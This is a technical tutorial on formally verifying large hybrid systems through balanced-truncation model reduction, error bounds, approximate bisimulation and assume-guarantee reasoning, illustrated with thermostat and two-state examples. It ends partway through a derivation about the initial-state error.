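# Model order reduction and assume-guarantee reasoning for verifying large hybrid systems

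## Why are large hybrid systems hard to verify, and what are the two ways to make the problem smaller?

A hybrid system has a continuous state that follows differential equations, and it can switch between modes with different equations. Examples include a room with a thermostat and a spacecraft that switches from its approach controller to an abort controller. Verifying such a system means proving that no behaviour the model allows breaks a safety requirement. Computers can do this for small models, but for large ones the computation often takes too much time or memory to finish. Two families of techniques try to make the problem smaller. Model order reduction, which comes from control engineering, replaces the system with a smaller model whose error has a proved limit. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which comes from computer science, splits the system into components and verifies each one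 under assumptions about the rest. Both matter to people who want proofs about AI systems, because such a proof would need a world model (a model of how the AI system's environment responds to its actions), and a realistic world model would be large.

### A room with a thermostat

Let $x$ be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius and $w$ the temperature outside, which may wander anywhere between 5 and 15. Every hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between the two, and the heater adds 2 degrees an hour while it runs:

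$$\text{on: } x' = -0.1(x - w) + 2 \qquad\qquad \text{off: } x' = -0.1(x - w)$$

The two modes are "on" and "off". A guard is the condition under which the system may switch modes. In this model, the heater may turn off once $x \ge 21$ and may turn on once $x \le 19$. An invariant is the condition for staying in a mode. The heater can stay on only while $x \le 22$, and off only while $x \ge 18$. Between 21 and 22 degrees, both the guard for turning off and the invariant for staying on hold, so the heater may turn off at any point in that range, which is a convenient way to model a cheap sensor. A reset is a change that a switch makes to the continuous variables. If the model also has a clock $c$ that counts the hours since the last switch, every switch resets $c$ to zero and leaves $x$ unchanged. Researchers call the whole description a hybrid automaton. Its state is the current mode together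 with the values of the continuous variables, and its state dimension is the number of continuous variables, which is 2 for the room with its clock.

The reachable set contains all states the system can reach from its allowed initial states under its allowed inputs. If the room starts between 19 and 21 degrees and the heater stays on for half an hour, the temperature ends up between about 19.3 (coldest start, coldest weather) and 21.7 (warmest start, warmest weather). Temperatures above 21 satisfy the guard, so they also become starting points for the "off" mode, where the room cools until it satisfies the other guard. Repeating these steps shows that the temperature can take any value from 18 to 22 and no other. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, compares the procedure to running every possible simulation at once, one time step after another, whereas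 an ordinary simulation follows a single start and a single weather record to the end. The procedure assigns no probabilities to the weather and includes every record that stays between 5 and 15 degrees, however unlikely.

A safety specification defines the acceptable region. For the room, it might require that the temperature always stay between 16 and 24. We prove this by checking that the reachable set never leaves that region.

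The exact reachable set is easy to find for one room, but the reachability problem for hybrid automata is undecidable in general, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more (Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám, 2017, *Divide and Conquer*). If a tool returns 17.6 to 22.5 for the room, that set is too big, but it lies inside the safe region, so the true set does too. Checking an over-approximation in this way is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe, but it can be inconclusive. If the tool had returned 17.1 to 24.3, the excess above 24 might be real or might come from the over-approximation. Simulations show only real behaviours, but the dangerous behaviour may be among those nobody ran.

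### The linear form

Most of the theory of reduction concerns systems of the form

$$x'(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t).$$

The state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future behaviour. The input $u$ contains outside influences, either a controller's commands or disturbances such as weather. The output $y$ contains the quantities we measure or care about. The matrix $A$ describes how the state variables affect one another, $B$ how the inputs affect the state, and $C$ which combinations of state variables make up the output. In the single-room example, $A = -0.1$, the input is the outside temperature and heating power, and the output is the room temperature. For a building of a thousand rooms, $x$ has a thousand entries and $A$ describes the heat leaks between neighbouring rooms. If only the server room has a temperature limit,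 $C$ is a single row that selects that room's temperature.

Such a system has an explicit solution, which later sections use:

$$y(t) = Ce^{At}x_0 + \int_0^t Ce^{A(t-\tau)}Bu(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The first term is the effect of the initial state $x_0$, and the second is the accumulated effect of the inputs. A linear hybrid system has one set of matrices per mode.

### What grows with size

The crudest way to explore a continuous state space is to divide it into a grid. With 10 intervals per variable, $n$ variables give $10^n$ cells, which is a thousand for three variables, a million for six, and more than any computer can store for twenty. Maler describes a less crude method that gives each grid cell its own linear approximation of a nonlinear system. He judges it impractical beyond 3 dimensions because a reachable set can spread from one cell into exponentially many neighbours.

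Modes multiply in the same way. When several hybrid automata run side by side, a joint mode specifies the mode of each one, so $k$ components with $m$ modes each have up to $m^k$ joint modes. Ten thermostats with two modes each have up to 1,024 joint modes, and thirty have up to about a billion. Some of these combinations may never occur, but if the rooms exchange heat, examining each room separately is not enough to rule them out.

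The number of possible histories can multiply even when the number of modes stays fixed. In *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues give a toy example in which a controller picks one of three speeds every ten seconds. A tool that follows each choice separately has to track $3^n$ branches after $n$ rounds, or roughly $5 \times 10^{47}$ after a thousand seconds.

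Purely linear continuous systems avoid most of this. A linear map sends a polytope (a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions) to another polytope, so a tool can move the whole reachable set forward with one matrix multiplication and no grid. Inputs make this harder because each time step adds the set of possible disturbances to the current set, which lengthens its description. For years, tools had to either keep the growing description or round it and let the errors accumulate. Maler credits Colas Le Guernic with observing that consecutive sets share nearly all their terms, so a tool can avoid both problems by keeping the sum unevaluated and rounding only a copy when it needs an answer.

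In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) analysed a system with one billion variables. They checked safety at specific time steps, and a system that large needed plenty of exploitable structure. Their method saves time by computing only the projections of the matrix exponential $e^{At}$ that affect the property being checked.

A yearly friendly competition gives a more sober picture of what general tools can do. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list the running times of the two tools that entered the category for linear dynamics, CORA and JuliaReach. Some of their results, in seconds:

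| Problem | Kind | Continuous variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | linear | 125,000 | 1,193 | 3,180 (discrete time) |
| The same, on a finer mesh | linear | 1,000,000 | no result | no result |
| Randomly generated system | linear | 5,000 | 26.7 | no result |
| Vehicle powertrain with backlash | hybrid | 51 | 227 | 0.009 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous, abort at minute 120 | hybrid | 4 | 10.9 | 1.17 |
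| Spacecraft rendezvous, abort at any time up to minute 240 | hybrid | 4 | 239 | no result |
| Brake with 1,001 timed switches | hybrid | 4 and a clock | 22.7 | 0.10 |

The powertrain, with 51 variables, is the largest hybrid problem in the set. The two tools' times on it differ by a factor of about 25,000, so times are a better guide to difficulty when compared within one tool. CORA took longer on a four-variable spacecraft that may abort at any moment in a four-hour period than on a random linear system with 5,000 variables. Many switches do not by themselves make a problem hard. The brake jumps 1,001 times, but a clock sets the instants, so there is only one way to continue at each jump. For the spacecraft, the tool has to cover every possible moment of aborting.

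Maler's explanation fits these figures. To pass from one mode to the next, a tool must intersect the reachable set with the guard, which destroys the unevaluated sum that made the linear computation efficient and accurate. With small time steps, many consecutive sets overlap the same guard, and each can start a separate computation in the next mode. Tools therefore lump the overlapping sets together, which saves time but loosens the over-approximation. If several switches are possible at once, the number of runs to explore can grow exponentially.

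Better data structures help only up to a point. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduces a representation of reachable sets that uses binary (on/off) variables, and tests it on heated rooms much like the one above. In one case, the reachable set after 100 steps was a union of 39 convex pieces, which the representation described with 1,003 continuous and 300 binary factors. The representation grows only linearly with the number of steps, while the number of pieces may grow exponentially. However, exploring the tree of binary choices is NP-hard, so part of the difficulty has moved from storing the set to analyzing it.

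Nonlinear equations cause a separate difficulty because they bend polytopes into shapes that are not polytopes. A tool must then enclose the bent shape at every step or approximate the equations piece by piece. For the competition's nonlinear category, the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes six tools applied to seven problems, only two of which involve hybrid behaviour.

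Reachability analysis can still be applied to some large hybrid systems. *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019) evaluates an algorithm on a hybrid system with 1,024 dimensions. The algorithm computes in low-dimensional subspaces, but this advantage may be lost when a system is strongly coupled throughout.

### Two ways to make the problem smaller

Model order reduction lowers the state dimension $n$. It replaces the full model with a reduced model that has far fewer variables, say 20 instead of the building's thousand, but takes the same inputs and produces nearly the same output. The standard method, balanced truncation, uses Hankel singular values to choose which variables to drop. These values measure how much each variable contributes to the path from input to output. Verification requires a proven limit on the difference between the two outputs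 that holds for every allowed initial state and input. If the limit is 0.3 degrees and the reduced model's server room never exceeds 23.5 degrees, the real room never exceeds 23.8, so a specification of 24 holds. If the reduced model reaches 23.8, the proof fails, though the building may still be safe.

Ordinary engineering practice does not provide that limit. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* that model reduction usually assumes the initial state is zero, whereas a safety proof has to cover a whole set of initial states. They derived limits that cover both initial states and inputs. In their experiments, systems with around a thousand variables shrank to tens, and the error stayed small enough to prove or disprove the properties being checked. Direct tools can now handle problems of that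 size, as the random system with 5,000 variables shows, so the case for reduction now depends less on purely linear systems and more on those that also switch.

Assume-guarantee reasoning attacks the joint modes and the branching histories. In the basic rule that Bogomolov and colleagues use, $H_1$ is a physical process, $H_2$ its controller, $P$ the safety property, and $A$ an assumption about the controller that is simpler than the controller itself:

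$$\frac{H_1 \parallel A \models P \qquad\quad H_2 \models A}{H_1 \parallel H_2 \models P}$$

The symbol $\parallel$ means "running together with" and $\models$ means "satisfies". One proof shows that the process is safe when it runs with anything that behaves as $A$ describes, and the other shows that the real controller behaves that way. In the example, the process is a variable $x$ that grows at a speed of 1, 2 or 3, chosen by the controller, and $x$ must not reach 4,000 within a thousand seconds. Here $A$ is the assumption that the speed always lies between 1 and 3. The controller satisfies $A$, and if $x$ starts at zero, it can reach at most 3,000 in that time. Using $A$ in place of the controller reduces the exponential tree of choices to a single branch per round.

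If $A$ leaves out anything the controller can do, the second premise is false and the conclusion may be false too. An assumption that is too broad keeps the reasoning sound, but the first proof may fail. For example, if $A$ says only that the speed lies between 1 and 5, $x$ could reach 5,000, so a tighter assumption is needed. Bogomolov and colleagues call finding the right assumption the hardest part of the method. The rule also requires the controller to satisfy $A$ whatever the process does. Many real components behave well only if their neighbours do, so engineers pair each assumption with a guarantee about the component's own behaviour, in what they call a contract.

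## How does balanced truncation shrink a linear system, and what does its error bound promise?

Balanced truncation takes a linear system $x' = Ax + Bu$, $y = Cx$ and removes the state variables that contribute least to the path from input to output. It considers both how much the input moves a variable and how much the output reacts when that variable moves, so a variable that the input hardly moves can still matter if the output is very sensitive to it. Suppose the only heater and the only thermometer in the thousand-room building are both in the server room. The heater barely warms a distant storeroom, and the storeroom's temperature barely affects the thermometer, so that temperature contributes little.

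Control engineers usually trace balanced truncation to Bruce Moore's *Principal component analysis in linear systems* (1981), though Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations*, also cite work by Mullis and Roberts from 1976. Guiver and Opmeer (2013), in *Bounded real and positive real balanced truncation for infinite-dimensional systems*, credit the error bound to Enns and to Glover, who derived it independently in 1984. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses the method to shrink neural networks during training when their layers are linear systems of this form.

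### The two Gramians

In this theory the energy of a signal is the integral of its square over time, which need not be energy in the physical sense. Two $n \times n$ matrices, called Gramians, record how much energy it takes to move the state and how much energy the state sends to the output:

$$W_c = \int_0^\infty e^{At}BB^{\mathsf T}e^{A^{\mathsf T}t}\,dt, \qquad W_o = \int_0^\infty e^{A^{\mathsf T}t}C^{\mathsf T}Ce^{At}\,dt.$$

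The controllability Gramian $W_c$ determines the least input energy needed to bring the system from rest to the state $x$, which is $x^{\mathsf T}W_c^{-1}x$. The observability Gramian $W_o$ determines the total output energy when the system starts at $x$ with zero input, which is $x^{\mathsf T}W_o x$.

Both integrals are finite if the system is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part and every disturbance dies away. Nobody has to compute the integrals directly. The matrix $e^{At}BB^{\mathsf T}e^{A^{\mathsf T}t}$ equals $BB^{\mathsf T}$ at time zero and vanishes as $t$ grows, so integrating its derivative gives the first of two Lyapunov equations, and the same argument gives the second:

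$$AW_c + W_cA^{\mathsf T} + BB^{\mathsf T} = 0, \qquad A^{\mathsf T}W_o + W_oA + C^{\mathsf T}C = 0.$$

These equations are linear in the entries of the unknown matrices. For the single room, let the input be heating power in degrees per hour and the output be the room's temperature above a constant outside temperature, so that $A = -0.1$ and $B = C = 1$. Both equations become $-0.2\,W + 1 = 0$, so both Gramians equal 5. Heating the room to one degree above the outside temperature takes an input energy of at least 1/5, and a room that starts one degree above produces an output energy of 5 as it cools with the heating off.

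Neither $W_c$ nor $W_o$ means much alone, because each depends on the units of the state. If the state is measured in tenths of a degree, $W_c$ becomes 500 and $W_o$ becomes 0.05, but their product stays at 25.

### Balancing and cutting

The Hankel singular values are built from that product:

$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\lambda_j(W_cW_o)},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the $j$-th largest eigenvalue. For the room, $\sigma_1 = 5$ in any units. The name comes from the Hankel operator, which, as Stanford's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) defines it, maps the input before time zero to the output after time zero. Define the size of a signal as the square root of its energy, written $\|u\|_2$. Then $\sigma_1$ is the largest possible ratio between the size of the output after time zero and the size of the input that caused it, if the input stops at zero.

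Balancing is a change of coordinates $\tilde x = Tx$ that makes both Gramians equal to the same diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, with the Hankel singular values on its diagonal in descending order. Tran and colleagues give the standard recipe:

1. Factor the controllability Gramian as $W_c = LL^{\mathsf T}$.
2. Diagonalise the matrix $L^{\mathsf T}W_oL = K\Sigma^2K^{\mathsf T}$, where $K$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection).
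3. Set $T = \Sigma^{1/2}K^{\mathsf T}L^{-1}$.

Substitution gives $TW_cT^{\mathsf T} = \Sigma$, and the observability Gramian also becomes $\Sigma$. The system matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and the output does not change. In these coordinates, moving variable $j$ by one unit takes an input energy of at least $1/\sigma_j$, and one unit of variable $j$ contributes energy $\sigma_j$ to the output, so a variable with small $\sigma_j$ is both hard to reach and hard to observe.

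A balanced variable is generally a mixture of the original ones, such as the average temperature of a wing or the difference between two wings. After truncation, the model no longer gives the temperature of every room, so any quantity that matters for safety has to be included in the output $y$ beforehand.

To cut, split the balanced matrices after the first $k$ variables:

$$\tilde A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & A_{12} \\ A_{21} & A_{22}\end{pmatrix}, \quad \tilde B = \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \tilde C = \begin{pmatrix} C_1 & C_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

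The reduced model is $x_r' = A_{11}x_r + B_1u$, $y_r = C_1x_r$, which amounts to setting the other $n-k$ variables to zero. If $\sigma_k > \sigma_{k+1}$, the reduced model is stable, a result Reiter and colleagues credit to Pernebo and Silverman.

### The energy bound

The classical bound limits the size of the output error in terms of the singular values that the cut discards:

$$\|y - y_r\|_2 \;\le\; 2\,(\sigma_{k+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|u\|_2.$$

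If several discarded variables share the same singular value, that value appears only once in the sum. The single-room example illustrates the factor 2. The room's only singular value is 5, and removing its only variable leaves a model whose output is always zero, so the error is the whole output. Steady heating of one degree per hour holds the room 10 degrees above the outside temperature, so the error is 10 degrees, twice the singular value.

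The bound applies only if the full model is linear, stable and minimal, with equations that do not change over time. Minimal means that the input can reach every state and every state affects the output. Both models must also receive the same input and start at zero. A non-zero starting state adds an error that needs a separate bound, and unstable systems do not have the Gramians defined above. The bound holds over any finite period as well as over all time, and *On the Input-Output Behavior of a Geothermal Energy Storage* (2022) states it in that form. The paper also interprets the sum of the discarded singular values as the difference between the output energies of the balanced and reduced systems when both start with every variable equal to one and receive no input.

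For systems with one input and one output, Minh, Batlle and Fossas show that the worst-case error is at least $\sigma_{k+1}$, the largest value discarded. Every such system has a balanced form in which each variable has a sign, plus or minus, that relates its entry in $B$ to its entry in $C$. Reiter and colleagues show that the worst-case error equals the upper bound if all the discarded variables have the same sign, which is always true when only one variable is discarded.

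They built a four-variable system with singular values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and signs plus, plus, minus, minus. Cutting it to three variables gave a worst-case error of 0.02 and cutting it to two gave 0.22, both equal to the bound. Cutting it to one discards variables of both signs, and the true error was 1.78 against a bound of 2.22. They took up the question after noticing that the bound was exact for a model of a power grid, in which the input and output touch one central variable and all the others connect only to it.

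Balanced truncation does not always give the best model of its size. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* notes that finding the best one may be computationally difficult. The classical error bound is appealing for verification because it needs only the singular values, so it can be computed before any simulation.

For very large systems, those values are hard to compute exactly. With a million variables, each Gramian has a trillion entries, which take about 8 terabytes in double precision. Software therefore computes approximate Gramians, usually as products of thin matrices, and builds the reduced model from them. The classical bound assumes exact Gramians, so it does not cover such a model. Zhang and Li (2024) address this gap in *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation*. A certificate for the reduced model has to account for the extra error from the approximate Gramians.

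### A two-state example

A balanced system is easy to build backwards. Choose the singular values and the entries $b_i$ of $B$, set $C = B^{\mathsf T}$, and let

$$a_{ij} = -\frac{b_ib_j}{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}.$$

This is a special case of the formula behind the four-variable system above. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A\Sigma + \Sigma A^{\mathsf T} + BB^{\mathsf T}$ is then $a_{ij}(\sigma_i + \sigma_j) + b_ib_j = 0$, so both Lyapunov equations hold by construction. Taking $\sigma = (1, 0.1)$ and $b = (\sqrt 2, \sqrt{0.2})$ gives

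$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -0.575 \\ -0.575 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.414 \\ 0.447 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = B^{\mathsf T}.$$

Dropping the second variable leaves $x_r' = -x_r + \sqrt2\,u$ and $y_r = \sqrt2\,x_r$. If the input stays at 1, the full model's output settles at 2.2 and the reduced model's at 2.0. The gap of 0.2 equals the bound, $2 \times 0.1$, so no smaller bound would hold for this system.

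It would be natural to conclude that the two outputs never differ by more than 0.2 as long as the input stays between $-1$ and $1$. That conclusion is false. To find the true worst case, compare the two impulse responses, which are the outputs that follow a single sharp kick. Their difference is

$$e(t) \approx 1.732\,e^{-1.575t} + 0.468\,e^{-0.425t} - 2e^{-t}.$$

The error's impulse response $e(t)$ is positive until about $t = 0.33$, negative until about $t = 1.95$, and positive from then on. The output error at a time $T$ is the integral of $e(T-\tau)u(\tau)$ over past times $\tau$. With a constant input, the negative stretch cancels part of the positive ones, which leaves an error of 0.2. The error is larger for an input that stays at 1 for a long time, switches to $-1$ about 1.95 time units before $T$, and returns to 1 about 0.33 units before $T$, because this avoids the cancellation.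 At time $T$ the full model's output is then about 0.03 and the reduced model's about $-0.32$, a difference of 0.35. A safety proof that widened the reduced model's outputs by only 0.2 would therefore be unsound.

The theorem bounds the energy of the error over the whole period but not its height at any one moment, so there is no contradiction. An input between $-1$ and $1$ over 100 time units can have an $L_2$ norm as large as $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the bound limits the $L_2$ norm of the error to 2. That alone would allow an error of 2 lasting one whole time unit, but a temperature limit applies to the height at every moment.

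A variant that Reiter and colleagues call singular perturbation balancing removes the steady-state error. It assumes that the discarded variables settle instantly, so it sets their rates of change to zero rather than the variables themselves. Reiter and colleagues note that it satisfies the same energy bound. In the example its steady output is exactly 2.2. But it passes 0.2 of any jump in the input straight to the output, which the full model does not do, and its worst peak error is about 0.69, twice that of plain truncation. Two reduced models with the same energy bound can therefore differ considerably in peak error, which is the quantity a safety proof needs.

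### A bound on the peak

The quantity that verification needs is the peak gain of the error, the largest output error that an input between $-1$ and $1$ can cause. It equals the area under the absolute difference of the impulse responses:

$$\int_0^\infty \left|Ce^{At}B - C_re^{A_rt}B_r\right| dt,$$

where $A_r$, $B_r$ and $C_r$ are the reduced model's matrices. Lam and Anderson (1992), in *L1 impulse response error bound for balanced truncation*, derived an upper bound on this area that can be computed in advance. Tran and colleagues print a bound of this kind, credited to a book by Obinata and Anderson:

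$$|y(t) - y_r(t)| \;\le\; \Big(2\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}(2j-1)\,\sigma_j\Big)\,\max|u|.$$

For the two-state example, the formula gives $2 \times 3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, which is above the true 0.35. But the constant 2 is too small in general. In a second example of the same type, with $\sigma = (1, 0.01)$ and $b = (\sqrt2, \sqrt{20})$, we again drop the second variable. The printed formula gives 0.06, while the area under the absolute difference is about 0.078.

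With 4 in place of 2, a short argument proves the bound for distinct singular values. Take any stable system with Hankel singular values $s_1, \dots, s_m$, write it in balanced coordinates, and split $e^{At}$ into $e^{At/2}e^{At/2}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\int_0^\infty |Ce^{At}B|\,dt \;\le\; 2\,(s_1 + \dots + s_m).$$

Now remove the variables one at a time, starting with the smallest singular value. When variable $j$ goes, the difference between the models before and after is itself a linear system, with at most $j + (j-1) = 2j-1$ states. The energy bound limits its worst-case gain to $2\sigma_j$, and no Hankel singular value of a system can exceed that gain. The peak gain of this one step is thus at most $2 \times (2j-1) \times 2\sigma_j$. Adding the steps from $n$ down to $k+1$ gives

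$$|y(t) - y_r(t)| \;\le\; \Big(4\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}(2j-1)\,\sigma_j\Big)\,\max|u|.$$

For the second example this gives 0.12, which does cover 0.078. The correction doubles the theoretical input errors that Tran and colleagues tabulate. Their safety proofs do not depend on the constant, because they estimated this part of the error by simulation, but the simulation introduces numerical error of its own.

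The weights $2j-1$ can make the peak bound very large for large systems. Suppose a model with 1,000 variables is cut to 20, and each of the 980 discarded singular values is about one millionth. The energy bound is then about 0.002, but the peak bound is about 4, because the weights add up to nearly a million. If the outputs have to stay within one unit, this peak bound is too large to prove that they do, although the real error may be tiny. The peak bound is therefore useful for a large system only if the singular values fall very fast.

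### Why some systems shrink and others do not

In some systems the singular values do not fall at all. For example, if a thousand identical rooms exchange no heat and each has its own heater and thermometer, all thousand singular values are equal. No room's temperature can be inferred from another's, so balanced truncation has no negligible states to remove.

Large systems are usually compressible because few signals enter and leave them. The matrix $BB^{\mathsf T}$ in the Lyapunov equation then has low rank, and Baker, Embree and Sabino (2014), in *Fast singular value decay for Lyapunov solutions with nonnormal coefficients*, observe that the singular values of the solution often fall rapidly in such cases. This rapid decay also makes the low-rank approximate Gramians for very large systems workable. For symmetric $A$, there are explicit estimates of how fast the singular values fall. According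 to *Combined Error Estimates for Local Fluctuations of SPDEs* (2016), the rate depends mainly on the number of columns of $B$ (the number of inputs) and on the condition number of $A$, which for a stable symmetric matrix is the ratio between its fastest and slowest rates of decay. If either is large enough, the estimate no longer guarantees that the singular values decay.

Those estimates do not apply to non-symmetric matrices, which most models of machines have. Baker and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues of $A$ also do not determine how fast the singular values fall. Earlier estimates suggested that the singular values fall more slowly the further a matrix is from normal (a normal matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to one another). But Baker and colleagues found a two-by-two example in which, past a certain threshold, moving further from normality makes them fall faster. In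 practice, one has to compute the singular values to know how fast they fall.

Diffusive systems such as heat flow are easier to reduce because they smooth out fine detail quickly, and little of it reaches the output. Guiver and Opmeer prove that closely related singular values decay rapidly for a class of infinite-dimensional systems that includes heat flow, those with an "analytic semigroup". Lightly damped vibration is harder to reduce because each mode rings at its own frequency for a long time, and the remaining modes cannot make up for one that is omitted.

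Two benchmarks from Tran and colleagues' experiments illustrate the contrast. One is a partial differential equation (an equation for a quantity spread over space) approximated with 84 variables, and the other is a 48-variable model of how a building shakes. Both have one input of at most 1 and one output. The table lists the peak bound for the part of the error that comes from the input.

| System | Variables kept | Bound as printed | Bound with constant 4 | Output limit in the specification |
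|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial differential equation (84) | 10 | 0.000000000027 | 0.000000000054 | 12 |
| | 6 | 0.0000055 | 0.000011 | 12 |
| Building (48) | 25 | 0.0072 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| | 15 | 0.084 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| | 6 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.008 |

The printed bounds imply that the average singular value of the partial differential equation falls by a factor of about a million between positions 7–10 and positions 11–20. For the building, it falls by a factor of only 3 or 4 between positions 7–15 and positions 16–25. Even with more than half of its variables kept, the building's corrected bound is almost twice the largest output that the specification allows, so it cannot be used in a proof. The bound is this large partly because of the formula, since the simulated estimates of the same error all stayed below 0.0005. Those estimates are small enough to be useful, but they cannot be used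 in a proof either without a limit on the simulation's numerical error.

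## How does a proof about the reduced model become a proof about the full one?

The error bounds in the previous section hold only when both models start at zero, and they can fail badly otherwise. In the two-state example, suppose the reduced model keeps only the first balanced variable, the input is zero, and the full model starts with its first balanced variable at 0 and its second at 1. The reduced model starts at zero and stays there, but the full model's output starts at 0.447. The energy bound and the peak bound are both multiples of the size of the input, so both incorrectly give an error of zero.

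Because the models are linear, the error splits into two parts that we can bound separately:

$$y - y_r = \underbrace{\tilde Ce^{\tilde At}\tilde x_0 - C_re^{A_rt}x_{r0}}_{\text{initial-state error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int_0^t \left(\tilde Ce^{\tilde A(t-\tau)}\tilde B - C_re^{A_r(t-\tau)}B_r\right)u(\tau)\,d\tau}_{\text{input error}}$$

*Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Control Systems Using Reduced-Order Models* (Han and Krogh, 2004) splits the error into a part from the input and a part from the initial state to make verification with a reduced model sound. Tran and colleagues later built on this split. The peak bound from the previous section limits the input error, so only the initial-state error still needs a bound. The full model's initial state in balanced coordinates is $\tilde x_0$, and the reduced model starts from its first $k$ entries, $x_{r0}$.

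### Keeping the two models together

Tran and colleagues define an output abstraction as a reduced model together with an error bound $\delta_i$ for each output. For every allowed initial state and input of the full model, the reduced model must have an initial state from which, under the same input, $|y_i(t) - y_{r,i}(t)| \le \delta_i$ for every output $i$ at every time $t \ge 0$, where $y_i$ is the full model's output and $y_{r,i}$ is the reduced model's.

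Computer scientists had long used a stricter idea called bisimulation, in which two systems match each other's moves and their outputs are identical. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relaxed "identical" to "within $\delta$", because exact matching limits how far anyone can compress a physical system. A $\delta$-approximate bisimulation is a set of pairs $(x, x_r)$, one state from each system, with these properties:

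1. The outputs at $x$ and $x_r$ differ by at most $\delta$.
2. Whatever move the first system makes from $x$, the second has a move of the same duration from $x_r$ that leads to another pair in the set.
3. The same holds with the two systems exchanged.

The systems are approximately bisimilar with precision $\delta$ if every initial state of each system is paired in the set with an initial state of the other. A pair that starts in the set can always stay in it, so the outputs stay within $\delta$ of each other. To prove safety, we need only the first two properties, with the reduced model matching every move of the full one. This one-sided version is called an approximate simulation. We need the third property to prove that the full model is unsafe, because then a bad run of the reduced model must have a counterpart in the full one.

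A safety proof needs only the distance between the two reachable sets. Girard and Pappas note that this distance is impossible to compute exactly for most systems with infinitely many states, so they use the stronger relation, which can be checked one move at a time. The precisions also add up when a model is reduced in stages. If a 100-variable model matches the thousand-room building within 0.1 degrees, and a 20-variable model matches the 100-variable one within 0.2, the smallest model matches the building within 0.3.

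In an output abstraction both models receive the same input, whereas in the continuous systems of Girard and Pappas disturbances are internal, so a disturbance in the full model may be matched by a different one in the reduced model, and finding the best match becomes part of the problem. The usual way to find an approximate bisimulation relation is to look for a bisimulation function. This function of the two states is never smaller than the distance between the outputs, and one system can always keep it from growing, whatever the other does. The relation consists of all pairs of states for which the function is at most $\delta$. Girard (2007), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Constrained Linear Systems*, reduces the search for linear systems to matrix inequalities and static games (one-shot optimisation problems with two opposed players), and implements it in a Matlab toolbox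 called MATISSE.

### Shrinking the safe set

Once we have the $\delta_i$, we check the reduced model against a smaller safe set. For one output, as in the server-room example, we lower the limit by the error. For several outputs, suppose each face of the safe set has the form $\alpha_1y_1 + \dots + \alpha_py_p \le \beta$. The errors can raise the left side by at most $|\alpha_1|\delta_1 + \dots + |\alpha_p|\delta_p$, so we subtract that amount from $\beta$. If the reduced model's reachable set lies inside the smaller safe set, then the full model's reachable set lies inside the original safe set.

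The space-station model has three outputs, and the final proof uses errors of 0.00044, 0.00028 and 0.0003 in them. One face of the safe set is $-440y_1 - 898y_2 \le 0.68$. The errors can change the left side by up to $440 \times 0.00044 + 898 \times 0.00028 \approx 0.445$, so the reduced model must satisfy the inequality with 0.235 on the right instead of 0.68, a reduction of about two thirds.

It helps to keep a separate error for each output. A bisimulation usually gives a single precision for the whole output vector, which here would be the length of the error vector, about 0.0006. The third output has to stay within ±0.0005, so tightening its limits by 0.0006 would leave no allowed range. Tightening them by the third output's own error of 0.0003 leaves ±0.0002.

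Tran and colleagues also move the faces outward by the same amounts. A run of the reduced model that leaves this larger set proves the full model unsafe, but an over-approximation that extends outside it does not. If the result falls between the two sets, their procedure adds one variable to the reduced model and tries again. For a pair of synchronised motors, they enclose the reduced model's initial states in a box, which may contain starting points with no counterpart in the full model. A proof of safety still holds, but a run that leaves the larger set from such a point would not prove the full model unsafe.

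### Why the initial-state error stays bounded

In balanced coordinates the length of the state vector never grows when the input is zero. A stable system can violate this in other coordinates, where its state may swell for a while before it dies away. To see why balancing prevents it, write the two Lyapunov equations with the balanced Gramian $\Sigma$ and add them:

$$(\tilde A + \tilde A^{\mathsf T})\Sigma + \Sigma(\tilde A + \tilde A^{\mathsf T}) = -\tilde B\tilde B^{\mathsf T} - \tilde C^{\mathsf T}\tilde C.$$

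Let $v$ be an eigenvector of the symmetric matrix $\tilde A + \tilde A^{\mathsf T}$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, and multiply by $v^{\mathsf T}$ on the left and $v$ on the right. The left side becomes $2\mu\,v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v$ and the right side is zero or negative. Since $v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v$ is positive, $\mu$ cannot be positive, so $\tilde A + \tilde A^{\mathsf T}$ is negative semidefinite. The squared length of the state changes at the rate

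$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\tilde x\|^2 = \tilde x^{\mathsf T}(\tilde A + \tilde A^{\mathsf T})\tilde x \le 0.$$

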